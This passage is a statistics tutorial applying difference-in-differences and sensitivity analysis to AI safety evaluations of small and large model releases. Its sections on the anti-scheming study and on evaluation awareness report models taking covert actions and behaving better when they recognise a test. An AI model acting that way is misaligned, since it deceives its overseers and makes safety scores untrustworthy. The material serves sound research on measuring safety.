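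Prompt formats are harder to fix, because a base model has not learned to answer like an assistant. In the same study, the share of responses with a properly closed reasoning section rose from 0% to 68% during general training. If a grader counts garbled answers as harmless, a base model can look safer than it is. If small base models also give more garbled answers than large ones, learning the format will change small and large models' scores by different amounts, with or without safety training.

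### Why the DID equals effect modification

With these two assumptions, the proof takes only a few lines. Every release received the intervention, so the observed change for a large release is Ypost(1, 1) − Ypre(1, 1). No anticipation lets us replace Ypre(1, 1) with Ypre(1, 0). Adding and subtracting Ypost(1, 0) then gives

ΔY = [Ypost(1, 1) − Ypost(1, 0)] + [Ypost(1, 0) − Ypre(1, 0)].

The first bracket is the intervention's effect on that release. The second is its trend, the change that would have happened anyway. The same steps work for a small release, with 0 in place of 1 for size. Let T1 be the average trend among the large releases and T0 the average among the small ones. Averaging ΔY within each group and subtracting gives

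DID = τem + (T1 − T0).

Parallel trends means that T1 = T0, which leaves DID = τem. Causal interaction would need factorial parallel trends as well.

When trends differ, the DID is biased by T1 − T0. Suppose that other tuning alone would have lowered harmful compliance by 8 points in the large releases and by 3 in the small ones. The bias is −8 − (−3) = −5, so other tuning accounts for 5 of the 10 points in the DID. The intervention's effects are −35 + 8 = −27 points in the large releases and −25 + 3 = −22 in the small ones. If other tuning had instead lowered the large releases' rate by 15 points, the intervention would have lowered the rate slightly more in the small releases (by 22 points, against 20 in the large ones), even though the DID would still be −10.

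Anticipation adds another term. If A1 and A0 are the average amounts by which the coming intervention had already changed the large and small releases' before scores, then

DID = τem + (T1 − T0) − (A1 − A0).

In the filtering example, A1 is −6, A0 is zero and the trends are flat, so the DID is −16 + 6 = −10. Anticipation that affects both groups equally cancels out, as a shared trend does.

### Placebo comparisons

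A developer can check whether small and large releases were changing equally before the intervention with a placebo comparison, which calculates the DID over an interval that ended before the intervention. If trends were parallel in that interval, the result should be close to zero.

In the famine study, Xu and colleagues used 1957, the year before the famine, as the reference year. Comparing it with 1954 to 1956 gave a difference of 0.32 deaths per 1,000 people between the two groups of counties (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.72), which they consider support for parallel trends. The difference for the famine years was about −2.3. They also found a difference of −0.81 for 1962 to 1966, and they interpret this as a sign that the famine had lasting effects. A comparison after the event can't serve as a placebo in the same way as one before it, because the event could have such effects.

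Suppose the developer of the invented releases had also tested an earlier checkpoint and found average harmful compliance of 63% among the small releases and 58% among the large ones. By the before test, these averages had fallen to 60% and 50%. The placebo DID is −8 − (−3) = −5, so harmful compliance was already falling faster among the large releases before the safety stage. Subtracting this from the main DID and reporting the remaining −5 as effect modification is correct only if the difference in trends would have continued unchanged through the safety stage.

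Model training often gives little reason to expect that. In Olmo 3, *Tracing eval awareness emergence* found that the models mentioned the possibility of a test more often after SFT, much less after DPO, and more again during reinforcement learning. The best placebo interval therefore uses the same kind of training as the safety stage, without the safety examples. More of the same training can also change how often a model mentions tests. The study started from the observation that a later version, Olmo 3.1, mentioned them nearly twice as often as Olmo 3, although the main difference was about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data.

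If a safeguard can be switched on and off, the developer can run a better check by testing each release with it off, then on, then off again. The two "off" scores should agree apart from random variation. If they don't, something else changed during testing, such as the grader or the attacker. Comparing the shift between the "off" scores in small and large releases then shows whether that change would bias the difference-in-differences estimate.

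A placebo result near zero is weak evidence when there are only a few releases, because the estimate may be too imprecise to detect a bias of several points.

### When one group cannot respond

Sometimes the intervention cannot affect one of the groups. Xu and colleagues call the corresponding assumption an exclusion restriction. If the small releases are the unaffected group, it says that

E[Ypost(0, 1) | G = 0] = E[Ypost(0, 0) | G = 0].

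The small releases' average effect is then zero, and τem is the intervention's average effect on the large ones. Universal exposure still formally holds, but the small releases serve as the comparison group, like the untreated group in ordinary DID.

Xu and colleagues find it plausible that the policy in the Chinese bond market study left one group of bonds unaffected. In December 2014, policymakers stopped investors from using bonds rated below AAA as collateral. AAA bonds remained eligible and AA− bonds were already ineligible, so the change should not have affected either. Researchers could compare these bonds with the AA and AA+ bonds that lost their eligibility. In the famine study, the same assumption would mean that famine had no effect on mortality in one group of counties, which Xu and colleagues consider implausible.

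A similar case for language models would be a safeguard that inspects images, applied to large releases that accept images and small ones that accept only text. If the test hid text requests in pictures for the large releases and gave the small ones a typed version, the safeguard could change only the large releases' scores. The developer would still have to assume parallel trends, which would be harder to defend because the two groups would take different versions of the test.

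A model that already scores near zero is a poor control because its attack success rate has little room to fall. According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. A new safeguard could not lower that rate, so the exclusion restriction would hold on this test. But other improvements couldn't lower it either, so the control would register only changes that made things worse. If general tuning would have reduced another model's rate by eight points, a control that starts at 1% can fall by at most one point, and the DID will credit the other seven to the safeguard.

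An attack success rate of zero may also reflect the test more than the model. In the Opus 4.6 figures that VentureBeat reported, none of 200 attacks in a coding environment succeeded, even without safeguards, yet the same model was vulnerable through a graphical interface.

### The anti-scheming study

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a before-and-after evaluation of two models, carried out with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Scheming means pretending to share the developer's goals while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured it through covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

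The intervention taught versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of anti-scheming principles and reason about them before acting. The principles include a ban on covert actions and a duty to report violations. The team tested whether the training carried over to new situations using 26 evaluations (more than 180 environments) that different researchers had built independently of the training tasks.

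| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0 | 0.4 | −12.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.7 | 0.3 | −8.4 |

If o3 is the large model and o4-mini the small one, the DID is −4.2 points. Its size is almost the same as the 4.3-point gap before training because both models ended near zero, so the model that started with more covert actions had the larger drop. OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count, and with only one model on each side, any other difference between o3 and o4-mini could explain the result.

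The reduction was smaller on an internal test based on conversations representative of real use, where the training lowered the rate of deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI says the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the methods differ, and that it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests.

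Covert actions increased when the researchers removed statements about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such statements. The models also recognized tests more often after the anti-scheming training. A lower score after training could therefore mean that the model schemes less, or that it has learned to behave well when it expects scrutiny.

The score alone cannot settle this, because the same drop in a behaviour can come from different changes inside the model. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed two other unwanted behaviours, repetition and agreeing with users to please them, through further training. SFT substantially changed the internal patterns associated with each behaviour, whereas reward-based training mostly kept the patterns and changed how often or how strongly the model used them.

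### Recognition of tests as measurement error

If recognition improves behaviour only during tests, the after score is lower than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose recognition lowers the after scores by two points for the small invented releases and six for the large ones, and does not affect the before scores. In ordinary use, the after scores would be 37% and 21% instead of 35% and 15%. The difference in improvement would be −29 − (−23) = −6 points instead of −10, so four of the ten points would exist only on the test.

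Assuming parallel trends does not solve this problem. If the safety training itself raises recognition, the DID can still correctly estimate effect modification for the test score, but it is a mistake to treat that score as a measure of ordinary use. If other training raises recognition, it may also violate parallel trends. OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities raised recognition.

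*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes further evidence that recognition changes behaviour. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model spoke less often of being tested and misbehaved more. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that this kind of intervention may also act directly on refusal, because the internal representations overlap. Misbehaviour could rise even if recognition played no part.

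The effect is easier to bound when models mention the test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence* summarises a study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which models said they recognised a test in roughly 3 to 6% of responses and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Even at the upper end of both ranges, this would change the overall refusal rate by only about one point (0.06 × 18). The effect may be smaller, since models also tend to refuse prompts that look like tests anyway. Comparisons across Claude releases may be affected more, because *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10 to 15% for Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models.

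Counting explicit mentions of a test can still miss the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often in test-like settings. When they removed every detected mention of a test from their main model's reasoning, its behaviour still differed by 7.0 points between test and ordinary settings. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that the different ways models describe tests have different consequences for behaviour, so a single rate of recognition may be a poor correction factor. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and acting differently.

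Recognition adds to the DID if it grows more in large models than in small ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured this in two sizes of Olmo 3, using prompts from an honesty test. Between the base model and the final reasoning model, the share of responses with at least weak signs of voiced recognition rose from 0.5% to 3.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.9% to 6.1% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Nearly all the signs in the final models were weak or ambiguous. With the 18-point refusal gap from the Goodfire study, the extra rise in the larger model would add less than half a point to the DID.

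Two sizes of one model family cannot establish a general pattern, and broader studies disagree with each other. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that recognition increases with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each of two families. He measured how well a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion, and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. In a family like Gemma 2, recognition could inflate the small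 models' after scores more than the large ones', and the DID would then understate how much more the large models improved.

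## When a difference between small and large models is causal

If no anticipation and parallel trends hold, the DID equals effect modification, τem. These assumptions don't establish whether size causes the difference, because they concern each release only at its actual size. Treating τem as equal to causal interaction, τcm, requires a further assumption about how releases would have changed at other sizes.

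### Factorial parallel trends

Let ΔY(g, z) be the change a release would show between the two tests at size g, with or without the intervention:

ΔY(g, z) = Ypost(g, z) − Ypre(g, z).

Each release has four such changes. Factorial parallel trends, as Xu and colleagues define it, means that

E[ΔY(g, z) | G = 1] = E[ΔY(g, z) | G = 0]

for both sizes, with and without the intervention. For ΔY(1, 1), this means that the small releases, had they been large, would have changed by the same average amount as the releases that really were large.

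The assumption would hold, apart from chance imbalances, if the developer had chosen each release's size by tossing a coin. It can also hold without a coin toss because it restricts only the changes in score. Large releases may have lower scores for reasons unrelated to their size, as long as those reasons lower the before and after scores equally. Xu and colleagues observe that some researchers seem to find this assumption more plausible than full random assignment, but they themselves consider it strong. They also consider it untestable because each release exists at only one size.

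Factorial parallel trends does not imply ordinary parallel trends. The ordinary version compares large releases at large size with small releases at small size. It would fail if size itself altered the trend, even if the developer had assigned size at random. The proof that τem equals τcm uses both assumptions.

Since every release received the intervention, we can write τem, which equals the DID, as

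τem = E[ΔY(1, 1) | G = 1] − E[ΔY(0, 1) | G = 0].

Factorial parallel trends makes each of these averages the same in both groups, so we can drop the conditions and average over all releases:

τem = E[ΔY(1, 1)] − E[ΔY(0, 1)].

Writing out the changes and grouping them by test gives

τem = E[Ypost(1, 1) − Ypost(0, 1)] − E[Ypre(1, 1) − Ypre(0, 1)].

This is size's effect on the after score minus its effect on the before score. By no anticipation, the effect on the before score is also E[Ypre(1, 0) − Ypre(0, 0)]. For τcm, we need to subtract size's effect on the second test without the intervention instead. Ordinary and factorial parallel trends together imply that E[ΔY(1, 0)] = E[ΔY(0, 0)], which rearranges to

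E[Ypre(1, 0) − Ypre(0, 0)] = E[Ypost(1, 0) − Ypost(0, 0)].

Substituting this into the expression for τem gives

τem = E[Ypost(1, 1) − Ypost(0, 1)] − E[Ypost(1, 0) − Ypost(0, 0)] = τcm.

The before scores thus stand in for a second test that nobody could run, the one without the intervention.

### What the before score removes

Xu and colleagues point out that a different condition also makes the two quantities equal. Let τ1 = Ypost(1, 1) − Ypost(1, 0) be the intervention's effect on a release if it is large, and τ0 = Ypost(0, 1) − Ypost(0, 0) its effect on the same release if it is small. It is enough that size is unrelated, on average, to both:

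E[τ1 | G = 1] = E[τ1 | G = 0] and E[τ0 | G = 1] = E[τ0 | G = 0].

By definition, τem is E[τ1 | G = 1] − E[τ0 | G = 0]. Under this condition, it becomes E[τ1] − E[τ0], which is τcm.

This condition is weaker than factorial parallel trends. With no anticipation, the before score cancels out of ΔY(g, 1) − ΔY(g, 0), which leaves the intervention's effect at size g. If both changes are unrelated to size, so is the effect. But the effect can be unrelated to size even when the trends are not. (We still need ordinary parallel trends for the DID to equal τem in the first place.)

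The weaker condition makes it easier to see which differences between releases matter. Suppose the developer cleaned the general training text more thoroughly for its large releases, and that this lowers harmful compliance by eight points on both the before and after tests. The eight points cancel in ΔY. But suppose cleaner text also helps a model learn from refusal training. The large releases will then improve more even if size itself has no effect. Subtracting the before score can't remove this advantage because it appears only after refusal training begins.

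The data recipe in the invented example works entirely in this second way. With either recipe, the small releases start at an average of 60% and the large ones at 50%. A developer who looked only at the before scores would conclude the recipe was irrelevant. A placebo comparison would not reveal the problem either, because it measures how scores change without the intervention, but the recipe alters the response to the intervention.

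### The gap between the two quantities

When the condition fails, we can calculate how far apart the two quantities are. Let p be the share of releases that are large. The average of τ1 over all releases combines the two groups:

E[τ1] = p E[τ1 | G = 1] + (1 − p) E[τ1 | G = 0],

and the same holds for τ0. Subtracting τcm from τem and collecting terms gives

τem − τcm = (1 − p)(E[τ1 | G = 1] − E[τ1 | G = 0]) + p(E[τ0 | G = 1] − E[τ0 | G = 0]).

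Each bracket compares the two groups of releases at the same size. If the large releases would respond differently from the small ones even at the same size, the brackets are not zero and τem differs from the causal interaction.

Half of the invented releases are large. In the earlier scenario where the effect depends only on the recipe, the effect averages −35 points in the large group and −25 in the small group. These averages would be the same if every model were large or if every model were small. Both brackets are therefore −10, and the gap is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−10) = −10. This equals τem, so the causal interaction is zero.

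The formula also works when size and recipe both matter. Suppose the new recipe adds 20 points to the improvement in a small model and 30 in a large one, while the old recipe gives a 20-point improvement at either size. The average effect is then −42.5 in the large group (−20 − 0.75 × 30) and −25 in the small group, so τem is −17.5. The brackets are −15 and −10, so the gap is −12.5 and τcm is −5. This is correct because larger size improves the effect by ten points in the half of the releases that use the new recipe and not at all in the others.

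A developer who only wants to know how the small releases would have responded had they been large can average the causal interaction over those releases alone. The gap between this average and the difference in effect between large and small releases is then E[τ1 | G = 1] − E[τ1 | G = 0]. It is zero if the small releases, had they been large, would have responded on average as the existing large ones do.

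### Comparing releases with the same recipe

If the developer knows what else varies with size, it can compare small and large releases that match on it. Xu and colleagues extend their results to this case, where both kinds of parallel trends have to hold only among releases with the same value of X, such as the same recipe. The estimate is the average of the DIDs within each recipe, weighted by the number of releases that use it.

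| Data recipe | Small releases, average change | Large releases, average change | DID | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | −20 (S1 to S3) | −20 (L1) | 0 | 4 of 8 |
| New | −40 (S4) | −40 (L2 to L4) | 0 | 4 of 8 |

The adjusted DID is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. The unadjusted −10 comes from the recipe. Releases with the new recipe improve by 20 points more, and the new recipe's share is 0.75 among the large releases and 0.25 among the small ones:

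−20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = −10.

The overall DID of −10 cannot be a weighted average of the two zeros. Xu and colleagues show more generally that, unless size and recipe are unrelated, the overall DID is usually not a weighted average of the DIDs within recipes, because it also contains a term for the different mix of recipes in the two groups. The overall DID can therefore be larger than the DID in every subgroup, or have the opposite sign.

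This stratification requires at least one small and one large release with each recipe, a condition called overlap. The invented data barely meet it, because L1 is the only large release with the old recipe and S4 is the only small release with the new one. If L1 had changed by −30 instead of −20, the DID for the old recipe would be −10 and the adjusted DID would be −5. Without L1, the developer could compare sizes only among releases with the new recipe.

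Adjustment can make an estimate larger. In the famine study, Xu and colleagues used regression to control for nine characteristics of each county, including grain production, education and distance from Beijing. The estimated difference in the rise in mortality grew in size from −2.32 deaths per 1,000 people to −2.79 or −2.92, depending on the regression. They still caution that income or the quality of local government could have influenced both social capital and the change in mortality.

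### Choosing what to adjust for

A variable is a good candidate for adjustment if size does not influence it and it may affect either the trend or the response to safety training. The recipe qualifies if the developer chose it independently of size, or if both choices depended on something else, such as the release date. The date is also worth including because later releases benefit from what the developer has since learned about safety training, much of which may be unrecorded. In data from several companies, the developer is worth including too, because a company that builds larger models may also write better refusal examples.

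Few developers have enough releases to hold all of these fixed by stratifying. Two recipes, two periods and two companies make eight combinations, and each needs a small and a large release. That takes at least 16 releases, and measuring how much results vary by chance would take more.

Capability is different because size affects it. If the recipe column in the invented data recorded low and high capability instead, the adjusted DID would again be zero. But if the large releases are more capable because they are large, and more capable models learn more from safety training, the unadjusted −10 is the relevant figure, as it was when the choice of size determined the recipe. Adjusting for capability would remove the influence of size that the developer wanted to measure.

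Adjusting for capability can also introduce bias, because capability depends on training data as well as size. A small model that is as capable as a large one probably had better data, so comparing equally capable models tends to mix the effect of size with the effect of data. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, warn more generally that adding control variables indiscriminately can create or amplify bias. The effect of size apart from its influence on capability is a different quantity, and a developer who wants to estimate it would also have to account for the other causes of capability.

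The before score, another possible control, is also partly a consequence of size. Comparing changes and adjusting for before scores can give different answers from the same data, a puzzle known as Lord's paradox. Xu and colleagues note that their setting is identical to one in which the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin analysed the paradox. In the invented data, the small releases start between 58% and 62% and the large ones between 48% and 52%, so no small release has the same before score as a large one.

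### Differences that nobody recorded

A developer can adjust only for differences it knows about. For unmeasured differences, it can use the calculation that explained the −10 as a simple sensitivity analysis, to work out how strong such a difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose some releases had more carefully written refusal examples, but the developer did not record which releases had them. If these examples add the same amount to the improvement at either size, their contribution to the DID is that amount multiplied by the difference between the proportions of large and small releases that had them.

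| How much more common the feature is among large releases | Extra change needed to produce the whole −10 |
|---|---|
| 25 percentage points | −40 points |
| 50 percentage points | −20 points |
| 75 percentage points | −13.3 points |
| 100 percentage points | −10 points |

The small releases improved by only 25 points on average, so better examples alone seem unlikely to add 40 points, but an extra 10 or 15 is more plausible. If the developer wrote the better examples mainly for its large models, those examples could account for most or all of the DID.

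Cinelli and Hazlett describe the same product as the confounder's "impact times its imbalance". In their main example, people in Darfur who had been physically harmed in attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. Perhaps people in the centre of a village were both more likely to be harmed and more favourable to peace. If those harmed were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the index by about 0.4 to explain the whole difference. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest that one could argue against such a large effect because the villages were small and fairly homogeneous.

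A feature can be related to ΔY because it alters the intervention's effect or because it alters the trend, and Cinelli and Hazlett's product covers both when ΔY is the outcome. Either would distort an estimate of causal interaction. If the developer wants just effect modification, only the feature's influence on the trend causes bias.

The product is easy to use for something that is either present or absent. It is harder to use for "engineering skill", which has no natural unit, or for several differences acting together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore restate the bias in terms of partial R². This is the share of the variation left unexplained by the other variables that one more variable would explain. They then define the robustness value, RV. A confounder that explains this share of the remaining variation in both size and ΔY would be just strong enough to reduce the estimate to zero.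 It follows from an ordinary regression of ΔY on size:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df.

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of releases minus the number of coefficients in the regression. For the invented data, the estimate is −10 and its standard error is 7.07, so t is −1.41. With eight releases and two coefficients, df is 6 and f² is one third, which gives a robustness value of 0.43.

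A confounder that explains equal shares of the variation in size and the remaining variation in ΔY would thus need to explain 43% of each to remove the difference. The recipe explains only 25% of the variation in size, but it removes the difference completely because it explains all of the variation in ΔY that size does not. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes, if one of these shares is below the robustness value, the other has to be above it to remove the difference.

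Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting the partial R² of size with ΔY, which would have revealed this weakness. It shows how strongly a confounder that explained all the remaining variation in ΔY would have to be associated with size to account for the whole estimate. In the invented data it is 25%, the same as the recipe's association with size. Their version of the robustness value that allows for sampling error is zero here, because the estimate, with a t-value of −1.41 from eight releases, was not statistically significant even before considering confounding.

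These calculations should use one average change per release, because size varies only between releases. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* adapts the method to such cases by using the variation between group averages.

Researchers must still decide whether a confounder of the required strength is likely to exist. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, observes that this decision usually depends on a direct judgement about the size of the bias. To inform that judgement, researchers can compare the hypothetical confounder with variables they measured. In the famine study, Xu and colleagues found that a confounder about as strong as their measured county characteristics would not eliminate the association with social capital. But Cinelli and Hazlett show that such informal comparisons can mislead, because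 confounding also distorts the apparent strength of the measured variables, and they propose formal bounds instead.

*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) uses partial R² in a way that is closer to the gap formula. Its two parameters are the shares of the remaining variation in treatment effects and in selection that an omitted variable explains. For releases, size would replace selection. But nobody observes the effect on an individual release, so there is less data for judging how much that effect varies than for judging ΔY.

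### What an E-value covers

Medical researchers more often report an E-value, which expresses the required strength of a confounder as a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. Mathur, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *E-values for effect heterogeneity and approximations for causal interaction*, extend it to differences in effect between groups. Let R be the larger group's risk ratio divided by the smaller one's. If confounding could bias the two groups in opposite directions, the E-value is

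√R + √(R − √R).

If it biases both groups in the same direction, the E-value is R + √(R(R − 1)), which is higher.

In one example, a study of education and dementia, women with little schooling had 3.78 times the dementia risk of women with more schooling, while the ratio for men was 1.09. R, the ratio of these two numbers, is 3.47, and the E-value is 3.13. To explain away the difference between the sexes, at least one of the confounder's associations with schooling or dementia, among women or among men, would have to be a risk ratio of 3.13 or more. Shifting the confidence interval to include no difference would require at least one such risk ratio to be 1.49 or more. If confounding works in the same direction for both sexes, these thresholds rise to 6.39 and 1.82.

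These E-values concern confounding between schooling and dementia within each sex. Socioeconomic status, for example, might distort the estimated effect of schooling more for women than for men. The E-values do not concern other differences between women and men. If the estimates are correct and schooling matters more for women because of the jobs they held, there is no confounding of this kind to measure.

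For releases, the corresponding confounder is something that changed along with the safety training, such as other tuning between the two tests. An E-value could therefore help address doubts about parallel trends. It would not help with the recipe, which does not bias the estimated effects of −25 and −35 points for the two groups as they are. A high E-value supports a claim of effect modification but does not show whether size is the cause. Mathur and colleagues mention separate sensitivity analyses for causal interaction.

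### If a random half had gone untreated

Bansak considers an experiment in which researchers randomise the treatment but not the moderator, the characteristic that may change the treatment's effect. He splits the data by treatment, whereas the usual approach is to split it by the moderator and estimate the treatment's effect in each part. Among the treated units, he estimates the moderator's effect on the outcome, adjusting for confounders as in any observational study. He does the same among the untreated units and subtracts the second estimate from the first. The difference is the causal interaction, because interaction is symmetric.

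Imagine sixteen releases, two of each kind in the invented data, with one of each pair chosen at random to go without safety training. Suppose the untreated releases would simply keep their before scores. The average rates of harmful compliance would be:

| Safety training | Data recipe | Small (%) | Large (%) | Large minus small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Old | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Yes | New | 20 | 10 | −10 |
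| No | Old | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| No | New | 60 | 50 | −10 |

With the recipe held fixed, greater size lowers harmful compliance by ten points among both treated and untreated releases, so the causal interaction is −10 − (−10) = 0. Splitting the releases by size gives an effect of −35 points among the large ones and −25 among the small ones. The difference is again −10 points, which is misleading as a measure of causal interaction.

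Adjusting for the recipe within each size group would not fix this, because randomisation has already balanced the recipe between treated and untreated releases of the same size. The large and small groups still have different mixes of recipes, and each group's effect is an average over its own mix. Splitting by treatment avoids the problem because randomisation gives the treated and untreated releases the same mix of sizes and recipes, apart from chance differences.

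The method depends on that randomisation. If the developer had been more likely to give safety training to releases with the new recipe, the two halves would have different mixes of recipes, and Bansak shows that estimating size's effect separately in each would no longer work. He also assumes that the treatment changes neither the moderator nor the control variables, that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that the researcher has measured every relevant confounder of the moderator. Instead of adjusting for confounders, researchers can estimate the moderator's effect within each half by another method, such as an instrumental variable, which is an outside influence on the moderator that affects the outcome only through the moderator.

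When every release receives the intervention, the before scores can replace the untreated half, as they do in the proof that τem equals τcm. The mix of sizes and recipes is identical before and after because the same releases took both tests. However, an evaluator has to infer from the before scores how size would have affected the second test without the intervention, which a randomised control group would have shown directly.

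### The effect of size on treated releases

Developers may want to make a simpler claim, that among releases with safety training, larger size lowers harmful compliance. This quantity is E[Ypost(1, 1) − Ypost(0, 1)], the average effect of size when the intervention takes place. The causal interaction is this effect minus the effect that size would have without the intervention. The two are therefore equal only if size would have had no average effect without it:

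E[Ypost(1, 0)] = E[Ypost(0, 0)].

Xu and colleagues call this assumption an exclusion restriction absent the event. In the famine study, it would mean that social capital had no effect on mortality in normal times. They consider this possible, though the original paper did not suggest it.

For the invented releases, the restriction is implausible because the large ones began ten points lower with either recipe. If that difference is an effect of size and would have lasted without the intervention, size lowers the treated releases' harmful compliance by ten points. The causal interaction is still zero. A developer who mistook the adjusted DID of zero for the effect of size would conclude that larger models were no safer after training, although they were. (The unadjusted DID is also −10, but only by coincidence.)

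The before scores provide a partial check on the restriction. Combined with the assumptions behind τcm, the restriction implies that size has no average effect on the before score either. If large and small releases with the same recipe have different before scores, the developer can use the DID in this way only after explaining that difference by something other than size.

### Llama at two sizes

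A difference between only two models is hard to attribute to size, as *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows. The researchers presented the same requests to models as part of an internal safety evaluation, as messages from a user in a live interaction, or as standalone requests. They used 20 requests, each in two wordings, and collected seven answers to every version. A separate model graded the answers without seeing the framing.

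The intervention in this study is the framing of the prompt, and every model received all three versions, so the framings can be compared within each model. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller one refused 19.6 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned an evaluation than when it mentioned a live user. The difference was 7.1 points for the larger one, so the framing's effect on refusal was 12.5 points smaller. Its effect on harmful compliance was 17.5 points in the smaller model and zero in the larger one.

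Burnat and Davidson call this comparison "observational rather than causal" because the two models differ in both the version of their alignment data (the examples used to train the model's behaviour as an assistant) and the capacity of the base model. Elsewhere they describe the alignment data version as the same for both. If it was the same, it can't explain the difference between the models, but Meta may still have trained them differently in other ways. With only one model at each size, they cannot compare small and large models within the same training procedure.

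Their other results suggest that training could easily produce a difference of this size. They also tested Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters before and after its assistant training. The base model refused 10.7 points less often under the evaluation framing than under the live one, while the finished model refused 4.3 points more often, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Training therefore shifted the contrast by 15 points without changing the model's size, which is more than the 12.5 points separating the two Llama models. This comparison is less exact because the base model's responses were much longer.

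Changing the grader could also change the relationship a developer finds between model size and harmful compliance. Burnat and Davidson used a second model to check whether the answers contained unsafe material. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, its verdicts agreed with the original grader's less often than expected by chance. The original grader measured whether the model had helped with the harmful task, while the second measured whether its text broke a content policy.

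## Regression with a continuous measure of size

Sorting releases into small and large treats a model with 1 billion parameters like one with 10 billion, and the result can depend on where the developer puts the cut-off. Regression can use each release's actual size instead. It can also include covariates, which are other recorded characteristics such as the data recipe.

Model sizes often differ by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to measure them on a logarithmic scale. Here G becomes the base-10 logarithm of a release's parameters in billions, and each tenfold increase in size adds 1 to G. Suppose the eight invented releases had these sizes:

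| Release | Parameters (billions) | G | Data recipe | ΔY (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | Old | −20 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 | Old | −20 |
| S3 | 10 | 1 | Old | −20 |
| S4 | 10 | 1 | New | −40 |
| L1 | 100 | 2 | Old | −20 |
| L2 | 100 | 2 | New | −40 |
| L3 | 1,000 | 3 | New | −40 |
| L4 | 1,000 | 3 | New | −40 |

Ordinary least squares (OLS) finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, which for these releases is ΔY = −21 − 6G. Harmful compliance falls by six more points for each tenfold increase in size, or by 6 × 0.301 = 1.8 more points for each doubling. With natural logarithms, the same data would give a coefficient of −2.6, which has to be multiplied by 2.303 to recover the six points.

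Xu and colleagues extend their results to factors with many levels. To interpret the −6 as effect modification, a developer needs to assume no anticipation and parallel trends across all sizes, not just between two groups. To interpret it as the result of making a release ten times larger, the developer also needs to assume factorial parallel trends across all sizes.

### Adding the data recipe

Let X be 1 for the new recipe and 0 for the old one. The simpler regression is

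ΔY = b0 + bG G + bX X + error,

which assumes that a tenfold increase in size makes the same difference with either recipe. Adding the product of size and recipe drops that assumption:

ΔY = b0 + bG G + bX X + bGX GX + error.

The predicted difference between a release of size g′ and one of size g is now (g′ − g)(bG + bGX X), which depends on the recipe. In the invented data, both regressions give −20 for the recipe and zero for size, so the difference of six points per tenfold increase in size disappears.

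A developer may have stored the data with two rows per release, one for each test. The matching analysis is a two-way fixed-effects (TWFE) regression, which has a separate intercept for each release, a_i, and for each test, c_t:

Y_it = a_i + c_t + bG G_i Post_t + bX X_i Post_t + bGX G_i X_i Post_t + error.

Post_t is 1 for the second test and 0 for the first. Subtracting a release's first row from its second removes a_i, turns the difference between the two test intercepts into b0, and leaves the regression of ΔY with the same coefficients. Size has no separate term because it does not change between the tests, so a_i absorbs it. There are now sixteen rows but only eight releases, so the standard errors need to be clustered by release.

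The textbook chapter *Difference-in-Differences* checks the simplest case with simulated data. The difference in differences calculated from the four group averages is 4.04, and the regression coefficient on the product of group and time is the same.

### Why covariates must be centred

In the regression with a product, bG is the slope for size when X is zero, which may not be a useful quantity. If X were the calendar year of release, bG would be the slope for size among models released in the year 0.

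The recipe shows the problem on a smaller scale. Return to G = 0 for small releases and G = 1 for large ones, and to the earlier scenario in which the old recipe gives an improvement of 20 points at either size, while the new one gives 40 points in a small model and 50 in a large one. The regression is

ΔY = −20 + 0G − 20X − 10GX.

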